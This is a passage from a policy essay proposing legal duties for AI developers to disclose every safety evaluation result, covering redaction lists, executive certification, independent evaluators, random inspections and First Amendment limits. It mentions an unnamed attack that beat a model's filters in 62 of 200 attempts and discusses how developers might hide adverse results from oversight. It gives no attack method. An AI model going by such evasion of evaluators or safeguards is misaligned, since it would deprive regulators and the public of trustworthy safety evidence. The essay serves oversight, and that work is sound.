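Much of this is sensible, but the tier can depend on the result. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model crosses a danger threshold, however, the developer may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level. This difference has a real safety reason, but it could let a developer publish its good results in detail and its bad ones in a word or two.

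A completeness duty could prevent this by setting a minimum disclosure for every result, good or bad. The public would learn what the test measured, whether the safeguards were on, the score, and whether it crossed the threshold. ISED recommends "selective disclosure", but it means withholding sensitive details, such as hazardous datasets, methods of attack, and test questions that could end up in training data, not adverse results. It notes that the reasons for withholding typically concern an evaluation's design. By that standard, the developer could withhold the technique that beat its filters, but would have a much weaker case for withholding the 31% result.

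Publishing the score while the flaw remains open can do some harm, because attackers would learn that the filters are worth another try. The Frontier Model Forum would keep such a finding from the public until the developer had fixed the vulnerability. That may be right, but the developer doesn't have to announce in the meantime that the risk is low. It could fix the filters first, launch without the claim, or make the claim and publish the rate.

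### A public list of what is missing

In a federal lawsuit, a party that withholds a document as privileged must describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim of privilege, without revealing the privileged content. Lawyers usually do this in a table called a privilege log.

Government agencies similarly list what they withhold in lawsuits over freedom of information requests. The practice dates from *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973). Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had asked for reports on how federal agencies managed their staff. The government refused in general terms, which left Vaughn unable to argue about documents he hadn't seen. The D.C. Circuit required an itemised index that matched each withheld part with the legal reason for withholding it.

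Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 contained the beginnings of such a list, as a footnote gave the reason for each of its five redactions. METR (2026) saw the redacted text and checked the stated reasons. It found that one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. METR would also have described the single public-safety redaction as protecting "public safety and operational security". These corrections are small, but they show that someone with access to the full text can check a developer's reasons for redacting it.

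Footnotes like these mark only what a developer wrote and then removed. A list drawn from the register would include all twelve evaluations, even any the developer had never written about. The table shows how the duty would apply to each.

| Evaluation | Published with the claim | Sent only to the regulator | Entry on the public list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine favourable tests | For each, what it measured, the state of the safeguards, the number of runs, the score and its margin of error | Hazardous questions and full transcripts | Questions withheld to prevent misuse and keep them out of training data |
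| Laboratory instructions (adverse) | 71% with safeguards off, against a threshold of 60% | The instructions and the model's corrections | Task content withheld to prevent misuse |
| Attack on filters (adverse) | 62 of 200 attempts succeeded | The technique and transcripts | Technique withheld until the developer fixes the flaw, with a review after 12 months |
| Planning an experiment (abandoned) | Stopped after 80 of 300 tasks because the scoring program failed | The 80 transcripts and the fault report | Partial scores withheld as unreliable |

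The regulator needs to see the abandoned test because a developer could blame any unwelcome result on a software fault. Officials could rescore the 80 transcripts, and if they found that the model had done alarmingly well, the developer would have to add the result to its announcement.

A completeness duty would still let the developer call the risk low. The developer might have a good argument, for example that it will fix the filters within days and that thieves are unlikely to obtain the model. But readers would see that argument alongside the results that count against it.

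In rare cases, even revealing that a test exists could be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a general finding could confirm a new biological threat. American intelligence agencies can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, and AI developers will probably ask for the same right. The law could allow this only when the regulator agrees in advance and sets an expiry date. The public list would still show how many entries the regulator had allowed the developer to omit.

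### Signatures and lawsuits

Someone senior should sign the list. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' periodic reports. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no false statement of a material fact and leaves out no material fact whose absence would make it misleading. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

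Executives who certify only "as far as they know" could benefit from not asking. The Act therefore also requires them to certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to them. An AI version should do the same, so that the head of safety would certify the search of the logs as well as its result.

A signed list of adverse results would help anyone who later sued the developer. Charnock and colleagues point out that sharing documents such as incident reports may open them to compelled disclosure, which could make a developer reluctant to give them to an evaluator. Developers that disclose adverse results could therefore face more liability than those that hide them, and the risk could also discourage testing.

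The usual reply is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from some legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. For a completeness duty, it could waive penalties for a developer that finds its own omission and promptly corrects it. The 1990s amnesty for the chemical industry suggests that such offers bring in a lot of old records. The law could also stop an opponent from using the correction as proof that the original claim was dishonest. Similarly, under American evidence law, someone who falls on a shop's broken step cannot use the shop's later repair to prove that it was negligent.

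A safe harbour should not go much further than that. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability", and strongly agrees. Suppose someone exploits the filter flaw six months after launch, and the victims sue. If the safe harbour covered the harm itself, the developer could release a model with a known 31% failure rate, publish the figure and owe the victims nothing. If it covered only the disclosure, the victims could still argue that releasing the model was careless.

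### Evaluators who control their own text

The regulator and the public also need someone who can say whether the developer has been honest in its list. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research institute GovAI, proposed terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The evaluator would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer would have a limited time to point out factual errors and ask for the removal of sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep control of the text and say whether any redaction mattered to its conclusions. The evaluator could also publish any remaining disagreement.

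Recent practice has been looser. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except what was in an agreed description of the work and its terms. METR's report on four developers also left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

Charnock and colleagues report that Amodei has proposed letting developers redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. This is the right principle, but the permitted categories are wide. A developer that ran its worst tests under its lawyers' direction could claim that the results were privileged. Almost any measurement of a model's abilities is commercially sensitive, and in November Anthropic removed most of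 the evidence METR had found most informative, largely on grounds of commercial sensitivity. A statute could solve part of the problem by forbidding developers to redact the minimum facts about each test for any of these reasons.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of the six METR evaluators now working at the company. METR had already published its report on four developers without needing their approval, but Anthropic could have vetoed several of METR's earlier reviews of its own risk reports. Charnock and colleagues discuss another option, in which the developer could block the findings but would have to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates to the public. They think this might persuade more companies to take part, but it would let a developer keep adverse findings from the public. Readers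 would still see that the developer had blocked the findings and could draw their own conclusions.

Evaluators also need legal protection and independent funding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. It also recommends standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

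Funding may be the harder problem. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators should avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess. A consultancy in a partnership of this size would have trouble meeting that test, even if its staff were honest.

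A deeper objection to relying on evaluators' verdicts comes from Cotra, who argues that AI companies' safety claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly, so outsiders should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. Scientists outside the industry would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from faster progress, so they might judge the same evidence differently. On this view, an evaluator's statement that the list of twelve is complete would be useful but insufficient, because other scientists would need the scores and methods to decide whether "low" was a reasonable description.

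### Checking with a small staff

A regulator could not read every transcript. Even where anyone can find breaches, as on the clinical trials register, officials have done little about them. Penalties for reporting too little can also encourage companies to report everything. American law, for example, requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse. It received about 36 million reports in 2023, and police have struggled to pick out the urgent ones.

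Random inspection would need far fewer people. Suppose a developer's computer records show 400 jobs that tested the model on biology, and four of them belong to an evaluation it never registered. An inspector who examines 20 jobs at random has a 19% chance of picking at least one of the four. Examining 60 raises the chance to 48%. To deter a developer that cares only about money, the fine would have to be more than about five times its gain from hiding the result if the inspector examines 20 jobs, and more than about twice the gain if the inspector examines 60.

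This works only if the records are complete and the inspector recognises an unregistered evaluation. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of confidence that an audit can provide, and judge the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, so a developer determined to hide a test could still succeed. The duty would work better against the more common temptation to omit a result that many colleagues know about.

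Private auditors could do much of the checking if someone supervised them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed American companies. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund that board, so it doesn't depend on the auditors it inspects. Private groups may also be able to grow faster than a government agency. METR, for example, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

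### Free speech and compelled statements

In the United States, a developer could argue that the duty violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. The most helpful precedent for the duty is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device. He promised they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission.

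In Zauderer, the Court held that a state may require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of their services. The requirement must be reasonably related to preventing deception and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. The case fits a completeness duty well because Zauderer's advertisement was a half-truth.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limits this permission. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. The notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and abortion was a controversial subject. The majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or purely factual, uncontroversial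 disclosures about commercial products.

A later case, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), is closer to AI. California required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they moderated such content. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment. It applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass, because it reasoned that the provisions forced companies to reveal opinions on controversial subjects and went beyond the terms of a commercial transaction.

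A requirement to publish "62 of 200 attempts succeeded" looks much more like a requirement to include the missing sentence about court costs than a requirement to give an opinion on hate speech. A developer could reply that the number is controversial because experts disagree about what such tests measure. Courts have not settled how much disagreement makes a disclosure controversial. The duty would be harder to defend if it made the developer declare its own model dangerous. The safest version would require scores and methods and let the developer add its own interpretation.

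A launch post that promotes a product is probably commercial speech, which gets less protection, but a researcher's paper on the same test may not be. Sending results only to a regulator would reduce the burden on speech but would not remove the issue. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit objected to reports that California could demand from online businesses about the risk of exposing children to harmful material, even though the state had to keep the reports confidential. However, those reports required judgments about lawful content, which a list of test results would not.

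### A duty to speak fully or a duty to report

Every design so far leaves a gap, because the duty doesn't apply to a developer that makes no safety claims. A flat duty, which applies whether or not a developer has said anything, would close the gap. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The public may not know that such a model exists, so a duty triggered by public claims might never apply to it.

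Anthropic has proposed another flat duty. According to The Decoder, the company's legislative framework would require system cards for high-risk models and regular risk reports. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

A flat duty has its own drawbacks. Lawmakers must decide in advance which risks and results it covers, and developers have less reason to look for dangers outside the list. A flat duty to publish is also harder to defend under the *Zauderer* precedent if the developer has said nothing that needs correcting. Nor does a flat duty prevent misleading announcements, because a developer could file a complete report with a regulator and still tell customers only about the nine good results.

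The two duties work better together. The largest developers could have an unconditional duty to register evaluations, send all the results to a regulator and publish the list of tests at launch. Any public claim would trigger the duty to publish the scores. If the developer in the example said nothing about biology, the regulator would still have all twelve results, and the public would see twelve named tests without scores. Experienced readers would be suspicious, but others would overlook the missing scores, so the developer would still benefit to some extent from staying silent.

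Lawmakers could reduce that reward by requiring developers to publish any result that crosses a danger threshold, whether or not they have made a claim. This would restore some of the constitutional risk. It would also give developers a reason to set their thresholds high, so the regulator would need the power to set or review them.

Small developers could be exempt from the flat duty but not from the triggered one. A start-up that publishes no safety claims would have nothing extra to do, but one that runs a test five times and advertises one clean result would have to publish the other four.
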